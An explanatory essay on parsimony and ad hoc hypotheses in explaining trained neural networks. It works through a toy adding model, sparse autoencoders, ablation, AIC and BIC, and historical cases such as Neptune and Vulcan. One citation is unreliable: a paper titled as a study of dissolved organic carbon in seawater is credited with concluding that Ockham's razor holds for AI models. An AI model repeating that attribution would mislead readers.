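# Parsimony in Explanations of AI Systems: When an Added Mechanism Is Real and When It Rescues a Failed Account

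## What makes one explanation of an AI system simpler than another?

Parsimony, also called Ockham's razor, is the principle that an explanation should include no more than it needs. The medieval philosopher William of Ockham did not invent it. The philosopher Elliott Sober notes in *Ockham's Razor* (2026) that many medieval writers took up the idea under the influence of Aristotle, who held that nature does nothing in vain. The principle has a particular use in the study of artificial intelligence, because researchers have to explain how a modern AI system works after it has been trained, and often several explanations fit. Developers design the training process, but the system learns from data how to perform its tasks. According to Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

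Suppose that a model has learned to add numbers from 0 to 99. A researcher proposes that it adds column by column from the right, carrying a one whenever a column reaches ten. This account fits nearly all of the model's answers. But the model answers 21 + 34 with 57, although neither column needs a carry and it gets similar sums right. A colleague notices that 57 is the correct answer to 23 + 34, a sum that occurred very often in the training data, and suggests that the model also has a memory of common sums, which sometimes overrides the calculation. This memory may be a real part of the model, or the colleague may only have named the errors that the first account failed to explain.

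The carry account may also have been wrong from the start. Sharkey and colleagues mention a real network that had learned modular addition, in which sums wrap around as on a clock face, so 9 + 5 gives 2 on a twelve-hour dial. People might solve such sums with simple carries, but the network had learned a strategy based on the Fourier transform, a mathematical technique for breaking a signal into waves. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. Someone who had started with the carry account and patched it each time it failed could have kept patching for a long time.

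### Networks and the tools for studying them

A neural network is a long calculation built from simple steps. The input, such as text or an image, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple further operation, and passes a new list to the next layer. During training, an automatic procedure gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The weights then stay fixed, while the numbers that the layers produce, called activations, differ from input to input. Each position in a layer's list is called a neuron.

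Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, and they often find them as directions. A layer with a hundred neurons produces a hundred numbers, called activations, which define a point in a hundred-dimensional space. Moving in a given direction in that space can raise some of the numbers while lowering others. In the adding model, one such direction might stand for "this column needs a carry", and the further the activations lie along it, the more strongly the feature is present. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions, as long as only a few are active at a time.

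To find these directions, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network with two layers. The first layer, the encoder, turns the larger model's activations into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number corresponds to an entry in a dictionary, and the second layer, the decoder, rebuilds the activations as a sum of the few entries whose numbers aren't zero. Each entry is one direction, which researchers hope corresponds to one intelligible feature. The rebuilt activations never quite match the originals, and the difference can matter a good deal. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 in which researchers replaced the real activations with the output of a dictionary with 16 million entries. The model then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

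While features describe what a network represents, a circuit describes how it gets from input to output. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that a researcher hypothesizes carries out a given task. Researchers can test such a hypothesis by ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of the network's activity and observing what changes. If a component of the adding model carries the one, removing its signal should change the answer to 27 + 15 from 42 to 32 but leave the answer to 21 + 15 at 36, because that sum has no carry. Researchers can also use activation patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another. Copying the carry signal from 27 + 15 into the run on 21 + 15 should change the answer from 36 to 46. Passing both tests is much stronger evidence that a component is the carry mechanism than a mere correlation between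 its activity and carrying.

This is close to the general standard for representations in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025). Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains networks by their internal causes. Following the philosopher Harding, the paper requires three things: the activations carry information about a property, the model uses that information, and an experimenter can patch it in to make the model process an input that lacks the property as if it had it.

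An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the network computes, including when someone disturbs the network's parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, in which the explanation yields the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, in which its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer. Column addition and a stored table of sums give the same correct answers, so comparing outputs cannot show which method a network uses.

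### The target of the explanation

Whether an explanation is simple depends on what it has to explain. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish asking why a model made one particular decision from asking how it solves a general class of problems. For the single output 23 + 34 = 57, "the model has stored the answer" is about as short as an explanation can be. Explaining addition in general this way would require 10,000 stored answers, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, while a description of column addition is the same length for 10,000 sums as for one. For a whole language model, which also translates and writes code, column addition is only a small part of the explanation, and it becomes more useful to ask whether other tasks share any of its parts.

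Which explanation is simplest also depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi limit mechanistic explanation to the network itself, excluding surrounding software such as the procedure that picks words from the network's probabilities or the tools it can call. If a chatbot passes sums to a calculator, the simplest true explanation of its correct arithmetic is that the calculator does it, but a researcher learns almost nothing from this about how the network handles numbers.

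How simple an explanation can be also depends on how exact it has to be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that one can only ever interpret a neural network at a given scale of precision. A coarse account can be enough to steer a model roughly but would be useless for guaranteeing its safety. At the finest scale, an explanation has to reproduce even noise. So two researchers can disagree over whether the memory process is needed simply because one wants to predict 99 answers in 100 and the other wants to predict all of them, without either being confused or disputing how the model works.

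### Entities, bits and programs

Even with the target fixed, "simpler" has several meanings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper about choosing between rival explanations, set out three measures, on each of which a lower value is better:

- Entity count is the number of separate things that the explanation posits.
- Description length is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, given the background knowledge that speaker and listener already share. A fair comparison also charges for whatever the explanation leaves unexplained, since otherwise a short false account would beat a longer true one.
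- The last measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that would generate the explanation.

These measures can rank the same two explanations differently. Suppose one researcher explains the adding model as a single stored table of the answers to all 10,000 pairs, and another posits a part that adds digits, a signal that carries the one, and a part that assembles the answer. The table is simpler by entity count, because it is one entity rather than three. It is far more complex by description length, because 10,000 answers at eight bits each take 80,000 bits, while column addition can be described in a few sentences. But the table is simpler again by the length of the shortest program. In a programming language with built-in addition, one line of code can print the sum of every pair, and that line is shorter than a program that spells out the columns and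 the carrying. The line is short because sums follow a pattern. A network that had stored the answers one at a time would not contain that pattern, so this measure should be used with care.

There is also no general method for finding the shortest program, so researchers who want numbers mostly work with description lengths instead.

Entity count is the easiest of the three measures to manipulate. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that it is often unclear what counts as an entity, and that counting entities treats a highly complex object the same as a very simple one. The table in the example counts as one entity only because "table" is one noun, and a critic could instead count its 10,000 stored facts. The carry signal is one mechanism, or two if the network has separate components for carrying from the units column and from the tens column. The arithmetic doesn't settle which count is right,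 and an author who wants a theory to look simple can nearly always find one word that covers all of it.

Philosophers face the same problem outside computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* entry distinguishes the number of kinds of thing a theory posits from the number of individual things, and reports that most of the literature reads Ockham's razor as a rule about kinds. Every verdict then depends on how one divides the world into kinds. The entry doesn't settle, for example, whether a newly found particle is a new kind of thing if it consists of familiar smaller particles in a new arrangement, and scientific usage gives no clear answer either. Similarly, a dictionary of 16 million directions can be counted as positing one kind of thing, the feature, or 16 million individual things.

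Economy in things can also work against economy in principles. When astronomers found that the known planets strayed from their predicted orbits, they could complicate the laws of motion or posit another planet, and by positing Neptune they kept the laws as they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to separate parsimony, in the sense of few entities, from elegance, in the sense of few and concise principles, and remarks that the two typically pull in different directions. (The terms vary from author to author. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, too, reserve "parsimony" for the count of entities, while Sober uses it for the whole principle.)

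Sober has an example from animal psychology where the conflict is harder to resolve. In some experiments, experimenters take food away if they see or hear a chimpanzee reaching for it, and the chimpanzees learn to reach where the experimenters cannot see. The chimpanzees may form beliefs about what the experimenters see, or they may only learn how experimenters behave in each situation. The belief hypothesis explains many experiments with one process, but that process is more complex than any of the learned responses that could replace it. The rival hypothesis needs a different, simpler process for each experiment. Each side can correctly claim a different kind of parsimony. An argument over whether the adding model has one general method or a method plus a memory can stall in the same way if nobody says which measure of parsimony they are using.

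### The complete trace

Simplicity is hard to define, but accuracy alone is not enough to judge explanations, as an extreme case shows. For any network and any input, a researcher can write out every multiplication and addition that leads from the input to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this computational trace the straightforward explanation. It amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input.

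They score the trace against a list of qualities that good explanations have, and it does well on many of them. It is causal, since it follows the steps that produced the output. It is also accurate, precise, and free of contradictions, and it meets all their conditions for a valid mechanistic explanation. But it treats every input separately, so the trace for 27 + 15 doesn't help explain 28 + 15. It predicts nothing new and appeals to no general law. Slightly changing a single weight usually doesn't affect how well the model performs, which suggests that much of the detail in the trace explains nothing. The trace also doesn't compress the network. If a network uses each of its million weights once per input, the trace for one small sum contains a million multiplications.

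The trace of 21 + 34 contains the complete cause of the wrong answer, 57. Its million multiplications also determine whether the model has a memory for common sums, but neither researcher could tell by reading them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the trace at what the vision scientist David Marr called the level of implementation, which describes the physical or numerical machinery. They look for explanations at the level of the algorithm, which can be described in terms of digits and carries.

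A description can be short without explaining much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a zip file of a network's weights, which takes fewer bits than the weights themselves but doesn't help anyone understand the network. They also discuss a primitive form of explanation that sorts inputs into groups and lets the model's answer to one typical member of each group stand for its answers to the rest. With few groups, this account is very simple and mostly wrong. Adding groups makes it more accurate, but it never describes a mechanism. Sparse autoencoders have a related limit. Sharkey and colleagues observe that a dictionary's errors shrink as it grows larger and sparser, but in the extreme it has one entry for each piece of data and is no longer an interpretation.

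A useful explanation has to balance accuracy and simplicity, and the hard decisions are about how to balance them. It can give up some accuracy to become much simpler, or accept a little more complexity to account for much more.

### Reductive accounts and added mechanisms

The claim that the model does all its sums by columns is a reductive account because it derives a whole range of behaviour from one mechanism or principle. Whether an account is reductive in this sense does not depend on how small the parts it describes are. The complete trace describes the smallest parts, but it is not reductive because it gives a separate explanation for every input.

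The proposed memory for common sums is an added mechanism, meaning a part, module or process that someone posits because the first account does not cover some cases. An added mechanism always raises the entity count, but it may shorten the whole description if a rule for when the memory takes over needs fewer bits than a list of the exceptions. So the extra part in the colleague's theory is not a decisive objection to it, just as the extra planet was not a decisive objection to the astronomers' theory.

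The addition's other implications matter much more. If there is a memory, it should have a location, and ablating it should make the model answer 55 for 21 + 34 but do worse on some of the common sums. If the colleague cannot say where the memory is or when it takes over, the only evidence for it is the handful of errors that prompted it. Philosophers call such an addition ad hoc.

Researchers face the same decision when a circuit keeps working after they remove a part of it, when a feature does not fit along a single direction, when they attribute goals to a model, or when they suspect that a model which reports on its own states has a separate process for monitoring them. They can keep the reductive account and tolerate the exceptions, add a mechanism, or give the account up. What evidence would show that the added mechanism describes something in the system, and what would show that it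 only protects a failed account?

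## Why should the simpler explanation be preferred?

An account of the adding model that includes a memory for common sums is less simple by at least one measure, because it posits one more entity than an account without it. That is a reason to doubt that the model has such a memory, but only if simplicity has something to do with truth. Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, regards the aesthetic and practical appeal of simple theories as obvious, but finds it puzzling how simplicity can be a guide to truth.

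The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two principles called Ockham's razor. One is that it is rational to believe the simpler of two theories, other things being equal. The other is that it is rational to adopt the simpler one as a working theory. A researcher can follow the second without the first by planning experiments around the column account while thinking that there is probably a memory too.

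Leaving the memory out is also different from denying that it exists. Sober, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, calls these the razor of silence and the razor of denial. "The model adds by columns" is at least as probable as "the model adds by columns and has a memory", because the second statement can be true only if the first is. "The model adds by columns and has no memory" has no such advantage, because the absence of a memory is a further claim that may be false. A reductive account, which says that the columns alone explain how the model adds, denies the memory, so this logic is not enough to defend it.

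Scientists sometimes defend parsimony on the grounds that choosing the simplest acceptable hypothesis has tended to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions how much this record shows. The preference has sometimes failed, as when the oxygen molecule turned out to have two atoms rather than one, and even a perfect record would not explain why the preference works.

### Flexible hypotheses spread their probability

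The Bayesian argument starts from the rule that evidence supports whichever hypothesis made that evidence more probable. The probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to all possible outcomes must add up to 100%, so a hypothesis that is compatible with many outcomes can assign only a little probability to each.

Suppose the researcher tests the adding model on 100 new sums. Under the column account, each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, which allows for occasional slips. The colleague's account adds a memory that sometimes overrides the columns but doesn't specify how often, so every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the test. Under that account, every number of errors from 0 to 100 therefore has the same probability, 1 in 101. One error has a probability of about 37% under the column account, so that result would favour the columns by about 37 to 1. Five errors would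 favour the memory by a little over 3 to 1, and ten errors would favour it by more than 100,000 to 1.

The column account was not favored in advance for being simple. The memory account was penalized because its fit was averaged over all the error rates it allowed, instead of being measured only at the best-fitting rate. A modest number of unexpected errors was enough to outweigh that penalty.

The Bayesian argument favours a hypothesis that allows few outcomes, which is not always the one with few parts. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, call the first kind of simplicity parsimony by constraints and the second parsimony by components. The two go together when each new part adds something adjustable. But quantum electrodynamics posits many components and makes extremely precise predictions, while some formulas with one adjustable number can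 trace anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant. If the colleague lists in advance which sums are in the memory and which other sums they will disturb, the account with two mechanisms may well allow fewer outcomes than "columns, with occasional slips". The argument would then favour the account with two mechanisms, provided the list is right.

Some Bayesians have also wanted to give simpler hypotheses a higher probability before any evidence. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed that this probability is 2^−k for a law, where k rises with the complexity of the law's equation. The philosopher Karl Popper objected that this breaks the rules of probability. Every straight line is also a parabola, y = a + bx + cx², in which c is zero, so "the law is a straight line" cannot be more probable than "the law is a parabola". One reply is to count an equation as a parabola only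 if c is not zero.

The same thing happens with the adding model, because the column account is the memory account with an empty memory. If the colleague insists that the memory contains something, the two accounts can't both be true. But the rules of probability don't then make the simpler one more likely, and anyone who thinks it is needs a reason based on what researchers know about networks.

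### Extra parameters and prediction

The predictive argument is that simpler accounts are less prone to overfitting. An account with more adjustable numbers, called parameters, can usually fit the existing data better, partly because it can match accidents that will not recur. It may then predict new data worse than a simpler account. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a formula that estimates an account's predictive accuracy from its fit and its number of parameters. In the 1990s Sober and the philosopher Malcolm Forster developed the idea into a justification for preferring simpler accounts.

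Akaike's formula is the Akaike Information Criterion, or AIC. Its main competitor is the Bayesian Information Criterion, or BIC. In a common form, in which lower scores are better, they are:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the probability of the data when the parameters have their best-fitting values. Suppose that a researcher fits two accounts to 1,000 observations, with these results:

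| Account | k | ln L | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism | 3 | −120 | 246 | about 261 |
| Two mechanisms | 6 | −112 | 236 | about 265 |

The second mechanism makes the data about 3,000 times as probable, which lowers −2 ln L by 16. AIC adds a penalty of 6 for the three extra parameters, so it favours two mechanisms. BIC adds 3 × ln 1,000, or about 21, so it favours one.

AIC and BIC differ in how often they select an idle mechanism. Under standard statistical assumptions, three useless parameters lower −2 ln L by about 3 on average, because they fit noise. About one time in nine they lower it by more than 6, which is enough for AIC to select the idle mechanism, and more data does not make this error rarer. BIC would select it only about once in 8,000 times with 1,000 observations, and even more rarely with more. If the second mechanism is real, the improvement in fit grows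 roughly in proportion to the number of observations, while BIC's penalty grows only with its logarithm. With ten times as much data, the second mechanism should lower −2 ln L by about 160, against a BIC penalty of about 28, and both criteria would favour two mechanisms.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Forster and Sober see no real conflict between AIC and BIC, because AIC can be used to seek predictive accuracy and BIC to seek probable truth. Statisticians more often treat the conflict as real and try to find out which criterion does best over the widest range of situations. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn thought the weight a scientist gives to simplicity is a matter of taste.

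In the example, Forster and Sober's view seems right, within limits. Someone who only wants to forecast the model's errors has reason to use both mechanisms. Someone who wants to know whether the second mechanism exists should be more hesitant, though a BIC difference of less than 5 points is not strong evidence against it. That difference corresponds to odds of roughly 10 to 1 if both accounts were equally likely to start with. It would be better to collect more data, which is usually easy when studying a network. The adding model has only 10,000 possible inputs. Once the researcher has tried them all, there are no new answers for an overfitted account to get wrong, so the predictive argument no longer applies to the model's outputs.

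The argument also does not show that simpler accounts are true. When data are scarce, a false account with three parameters can predict better than a true one with six, because a small sample gives poor estimates of all six.

### Comparing whole mechanisms

AIC and BIC can help with some parts of a mechanistic explanation. Suppose the memory overrides the columns more often for sums that were more common in training. The override rate may rise steadily with a sum's frequency, or it may jump at some threshold. Each version is a curve with a few parameters, so either criterion can compare the two versions.

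Criteria that count parameters are of little help in comparing complete mechanistic explanations. A complete explanation specifies which parts exist, what each does and how they interact, and none of these is a number adjusted to fit the data. Splitting the carry signal into two parts changes the explanation without necessarily changing the number of parameters. In astronomy, too, the number of parameters is different from the number of things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an elliptical orbit takes more parameters to describe than a circular one but doesn't require more planets.

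L is also a problem, because two accounts that disagree only about the inside of the network can have the same L and k, and therefore the same score, even though a single ablation might refute one of them. Researchers could count ablation results as data, but each explanation would then have to give a probability for every result. Few mechanistic explanations are that complete, and many leave some parts unanalysed. Comparing whole mechanisms requires a method that also takes their structure into account, and description length is one candidate.

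### Ease of use

The pragmatic argument is that shorter accounts are easier to remember, check and apply. Dubova and colleagues mention simple decision trees that have helped doctors decide which accident victims to treat first. An easily understood account also makes a good working theory, because it is clear what would count against it. A researcher who believes the adding model adds column by column knows to look for a carry signal.

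Having few parts doesn't guarantee any of this. Dubova and colleagues cite an experiment in which academic economists drew faulty conclusions from a one-variable statistical model. They also describe a model of working memory with thousands of simulated neurons, which is hard to follow neuron by neuron but makes sense to a scientist who thinks in terms of brain areas. It is also unclear what practical harm comes from positing an extra kind of thing, since the addition often shortens the rest of the theory, as positing Neptune did.

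The philosopher W. V. O. Quine held that practical advantages are themselves rational grounds for choosing between theories. This is plausible for choosing a working theory, but practical advantages are a weak reason to believe that the adding model has no memory, because training did not shape the network to be convenient to study.

The feeling that a simple explanation must be right is not much evidence that it is. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* that people tend to prefer the simpler of two explanations for uncertain data, in a way that matches formal penalties on flexibility. The preference persisted even when it was a disadvantage.

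### When complex models do better

Dubova and colleagues question the use of parsimony as a proxy for predictive accuracy and several other aims. Their main evidence on prediction is double descent, in which a model's prediction error can first rise as it gains parameters, as expected from overfitting, and then fall again. They illustrate this by fitting polynomials of degree 1, 3, 20 and 1,000 to data from a cubic curve. The polynomial of degree 3 predicts well, but so does the polynomial of degree 1,000. Although the latter has far more parameters than there are data points, the fitting procedure produces a smooth curve. The number of parameters, which AIC and BIC penalise, can therefore be a poor guide to how flexible a model is in practice.

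Leaving out a real factor can also distort the estimates of the remaining factors. In one analysis the article describes, LEGO sets for older children appear more expensive, less expensive or no different, depending on whether the analysis includes factors such as the number and weight of the pieces. If the adding model does have a memory, a researcher who leaves it out may conclude instead that the carry signal is unreliable.

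Dubova and colleagues also doubt that simple theories are always good guides for research. In a computer simulation by Dubova and others, communities of scientists with inaccurate models of the world learned better ones when they chose experiments at random than when they let their current models guide the choice. This weakens the pragmatic argument, although the simulation may leave out much of what makes a working theory useful.

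The article recommends using simple and complex models together. Sometimes the best approach is to fit a complex model first and then compress it. For example, psychologists fitted a large machine-learning model to about 40 million human decisions about moral dilemmas and used it to improve simpler theories of moral judgement. The article leaves open how well models with very many parameters predict in entirely new settings.

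Nobody appears to have published a direct reply, but *Global cycling of dissolved organic carbon between seawater and sediments* reports a result that favors parsimony. Two kinds of neural network predicted less well as the number of hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training, increased. The study concludes that Ockham's razor holds for AI models, which is a broad claim to base on one problem. The two results are compatible if the value of parsimony depends on the problem.

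Sober defends a general version of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that appeals to parsimony always rest on background assumptions about the subject matter, so a good reason for parsimony in one field may be irrelevant in another. For neural networks, the relevant assumption is that training tends to produce simple things.

### Is a trained network simple?

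Large networks often have many more weights than training examples, so they could fit the examples in an enormous number of ways, nearly all of which would give bad answers to new inputs. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) investigated why networks nevertheless do well on new inputs. They used networks that take seven bits as input and return one bit. Such a network has 128 possible inputs, so the function it computes can be written as a list of 128 output bits, and there are about 3 × 10^38 possible functions. They measured a function's complexity by how far a standard compression method could shorten its list.

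They first set the weights at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which function the network computed each time. A given simple function came up far more often than a given complex one. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^−K, where K is its complexity, while the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. These effects cancel out, so the networks were about equally likely to compute a function of low, medium or high complexity. By contrast, a function picked at random from all the functions would almost always be complex.

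Mingard and colleagues tested whether this bias explains good predictions by weakening it, which they could do in one type of network by drawing the initial weights from a wider range. They trained each network until it made no errors on 64 of the inputs, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training inputs perfectly, and choosing among them at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. When the correct function was simple, strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than weakly biased ones. When it was very complex, both did badly. Even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the vast number of complex functions.

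The 2023 preprint of this work, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, reports a similar pattern in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Weakening the bias made them worse at classifying new images. With the digits, the bias had less effect when the researchers corrupted a quarter or half of the training labels, which makes the correct function more complex. This evidence is less direct because the networks were too large for the full calculation. Mingard and colleagues caution that simplicity is only one of many biases in networks, and that much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 probably comes from other biases.

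These results give the kind of reason Sober requires for expecting networks to behave in simple ways when their training data have a simple pattern. Training is more likely to produce a single rule that covers all 10,000 sums than an arbitrary patchwork of answers.

They give much less reason to expect a simple mechanism, because the measure of complexity applies to the outputs and not to the weights. The small networks in the experiment had well over 10,000 weights for a function of 128 bits. No function is simpler than one that always returns 0, but a network might compute it with two elaborate calculations that cancel each other out. A simple function is probable in this experiment because very many settings of the weights produce it, and those settings need not share any tidy internal structure. The network that did clock arithmetic is a real example, since it used Fourier transforms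 to compute a function that takes only one line to state.

Column addition and a stored table give the same answers, so they have the same complexity on this measure. To show that training favours one over the other, researchers would have to compare how many weight settings implement each mechanism, but Mingard and colleagues counted settings only by the function they produce.

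## When is an added mechanism ad hoc?

By the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the orbit that Newton's law of gravity predicted. The observations might have contained errors, gravity might have worked differently so far from the sun, or an unseen planet might have been pulling Uranus off course. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed there was a planet and calculated where it had to be. His letter reached the Berlin Observatory on 23 September 1846. That night Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest found Neptune in less than an hour, less than one degree from the predicted position.

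Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slowly from one orbit to the next, and over a century it shifts 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) further than Newton's law predicts. In 1859 Le Verrier proposed that another planet, or a belt of asteroids, was circling the sun inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor then wrote to him about seeing a small black dot cross the sun. After interviewing the doctor, Le Verrier announced the discovery of the planet Vulcan and calculated its orbit. He repeatedly predicted when Vulcan would next cross the sun, and when the planet failed to appear, he adjusted its orbit. Astronomers kept looking for it during eclipses until 1908. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity, which treats gravity as the curvature of space and time, accounted for the whole 43 arcseconds without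 an extra planet.

Both times, Le Verrier kept the law of gravity and proposed an unseen planet to save it. Nobody could have told from the form of the hypotheses which planet existed, and the success with Neptune made Vulcan more credible. The colleague who adds a memory to the column account of the adding model is in the position Le Verrier was in before astronomers searched for the planets. Philosophers disagree about what support an addition needs, beyond the anomaly that prompted it, to avoid being ad hoc.

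### Epicycles

"Epicycle" has become a common name for an ad hoc addition. In Ptolemy's astronomy, a planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves along a larger circle around the Earth. In the usual story, astronomers kept adding epicycles when their predictions failed, until Copernicus put the sun at the centre and eliminated them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a version of this story to illustrate simplicity, contrasting Ptolemy's epicycles with a "Copernican" explanation in which the planets orbit the sun in ellipses.

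But Copernicus kept the circles and made heavy use of epicycles, as Schindler notes in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* (2018). The ellipses came from Johannes Kepler, who published them in 1609, more than sixty years after Copernicus's book. So the example works for Kepler but not for Copernicus.

Copernicus complained that the parts of the Ptolemaic system did not belong together. He compared it to a figure assembled from the limbs of different models, "a monster rather than a man". For example, Mercury never appears more than 28 degrees from the sun, and Venus never more than 47. Nothing in Ptolemy's system prevents them from appearing farther from the sun, so astronomers stipulated that the centres of their epicycles always lie on the line between the Earth and the sun. In Copernicus's system, both planets circle the sun inside the Earth's orbit, so they cannot appear far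 from it. The maximum angle also gives the size of the orbit relative to the Earth's. The sine of 47 degrees is about 0.73, so if the orbits are circles, Venus is about 0.73 times as far from the sun as the Earth is.

The Ptolemaic and Copernican systems both correctly predicted that Venus would stay near the sun. Ptolemaic astronomers got this result by stipulating that the center of Venus's epicycle moved around the earth in step with the sun. Schindler considers the stipulation ad hoc because they had no reason to believe it except that it gave the right answer.

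Copernicus needed an ad hoc assumption too. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but nobody could detect such a shift. He therefore supposed that the stars were much further away than most astronomers thought, which conflicted with the accepted theories of his time. He was right, and astronomers observed the shift in the nineteenth century. Calling a hypothesis ad hoc criticizes the support it has at a particular time, and some poorly supported hypotheses are true.

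### New tests and new successes

Karl Popper objected to ad hoc hypotheses because nobody could test them independently of the anomaly they explained. If the colleague claims only that the adding model has a memory for whichever sums it gets wrong, the claim fits every possible error, so no error can refute the column account. The colleague could make the claim testable by specifying that the memory holds the fifty most common sums in the training data. Anyone could then check whether the errors resemble the answers to those sums.

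A hypothesis can be testable and still be the kind of rescue that Popper wanted to exclude, as his own main example shows. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, so its measured speed should have depended on how the apparatus was moving through it. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this variation and did not find it. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald responded that objects shrink in the direction of their motion, by just enough to hide the variation. Popper cited this as a hypothesis that could not be tested independently. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that it did make a further prediction, which another experiment had refuted. Popper conceded the point, although he still considered the hypothesis less testable than Einstein's theory.

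Lakatos, in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), judged theories by how they change over time. He described a research programme as having a hard core of central claims, which its supporters do not give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions, which they can adjust. An adjustment is progressive if it makes new predictions and at least some of them come true. A programme is degenerating if its adjustments only deal with known problems.

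Neptune was a progressive addition to Newtonian astronomy. Astronomers found the planet where Le Verrier expected it, and it also explained an old puzzle, because observers in Paris had logged it in 1795 as a star whose position seemed to change between two nights. Le Verrier's revisions of Vulcan's orbit were degenerating, because each one accounted only for the latest failure, and the next prediction failed too. The memory hypothesis would also be degenerating if the colleague responded to every new error by declaring that this sum, too, must be in the memory.

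Lakatos allowed scientists to stay with a degenerating programme for a while because it might recover. This is sensible, but he set no deadline, so his criterion is much easier to apply in retrospect than at the time. The search for Vulcan, for example, lasted about fifty years.

### Reasons from theory

Many philosophers have held that a hypothesis is ad hoc if its only evidence is the anomaly it was introduced to explain. Schindler argues that this condition is neither necessary nor sufficient. Before Galle observed Neptune, there was no other evidence for the hypothesis that the planet existed, yet there is no sign that astronomers of the time considered it ad hoc. Conversely, a creationist might claim that God made all fossils and put them in the rock. Every newly discovered fossil fits this claim, so it keeps gaining evidence of a sort, but it remains ad hoc.

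Schindler discusses a harder case from particle physics, the Higgs mechanism, which explains how particles get their mass. Physicists had called it ad hoc, partly because they had to enter many of the masses by hand from experimental results. The discovery of the Higgs particle was strong evidence for the mechanism but did not explain why the masses have the values they do.

Under his own definition, a hypothesis introduced to save a theory from awkward data is ad hoc if the data are evidence for it, but neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it rather than its opposite. The reason can be a derivation, a cause or a known regularity, but the theory that provides it must itself have empirical support. Ad hocness comes in degrees because such reasons can be stronger or weaker. Newton's theory, for example, gave a good reason to infer Neptune's existence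 from irregularities in Uranus's orbit.

Lorentz's behaviour fits this definition fairly well. He admitted that his theory gave no reason for one of the assumptions behind the shrinking of objects. To make the assumption more plausible, he offered a theoretical reason for it, suggesting that the forces between molecules travel through the ether, as electric forces do. Schindler does not think this reason was a good one. In 1915 Lorentz told Einstein that the contraction hypothesis would have seemed less ad hoc if he had stressed this reason more.

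Others doubt there is anything objective to define. The philosopher J. C. Hunt concluded in 2012 that there are no ad hoc or non-ad hoc hypotheses, "only hypotheses". Schindler replies that scientists could then patch any theory at will, and would have little basis for choosing between theories that all fit the data. But he doesn't ban ad hoc hypotheses. Max Planck introduced the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts solely to fit measurements of radiation, and physicists worked for decades to find a theory that would justify it.

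Vulcan shows a limit of the coherentist account. Newton's theory supported Vulcan in the same way as it supported Neptune, so Vulcan was not ad hoc by this standard either. That is probably the right verdict on Le Verrier's original proposal, which was a reasonable mistake. But the reason for believing in Vulcan came from the theory that Mercury's orbit had put in doubt. A researcher who defends the memory because it fits well with column addition is open to the same criticism. A better reason would be one that doesn't depend on the column account, such as the fact that similar networks are known to store common training examples.

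*The magic of ad hoc solutions* instead defines a solution as ad hoc if no explanation backs it or if it does not diagnose the problem. Under this definition, a bare appeal to "a memory" would be ad hoc even if such memories are common, because it doesn't explain why 21 + 34 brings up the answer to 23 + 34 while similar sums do not. The colleague could improve the hypothesis by proposing that the model looks up sums by approximate match, and showing why 21 + 34 matches closely enough and its neighbours don't.

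### Explanations that are hard to vary

The physicist David Deutsch argues that a good explanation must be hard to vary as well as testable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt his example of the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter is sad whenever her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. The myth is testable, and it is false because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, while Australia has its winter during the Greek summer. It is also easy to vary, because its defenders could change the characters or their motives and keep the same predictions. The modern explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half of the year. Every detail of it is needed to explain the seasons, and it correctly implies that they are reversed in the two hemispheres.

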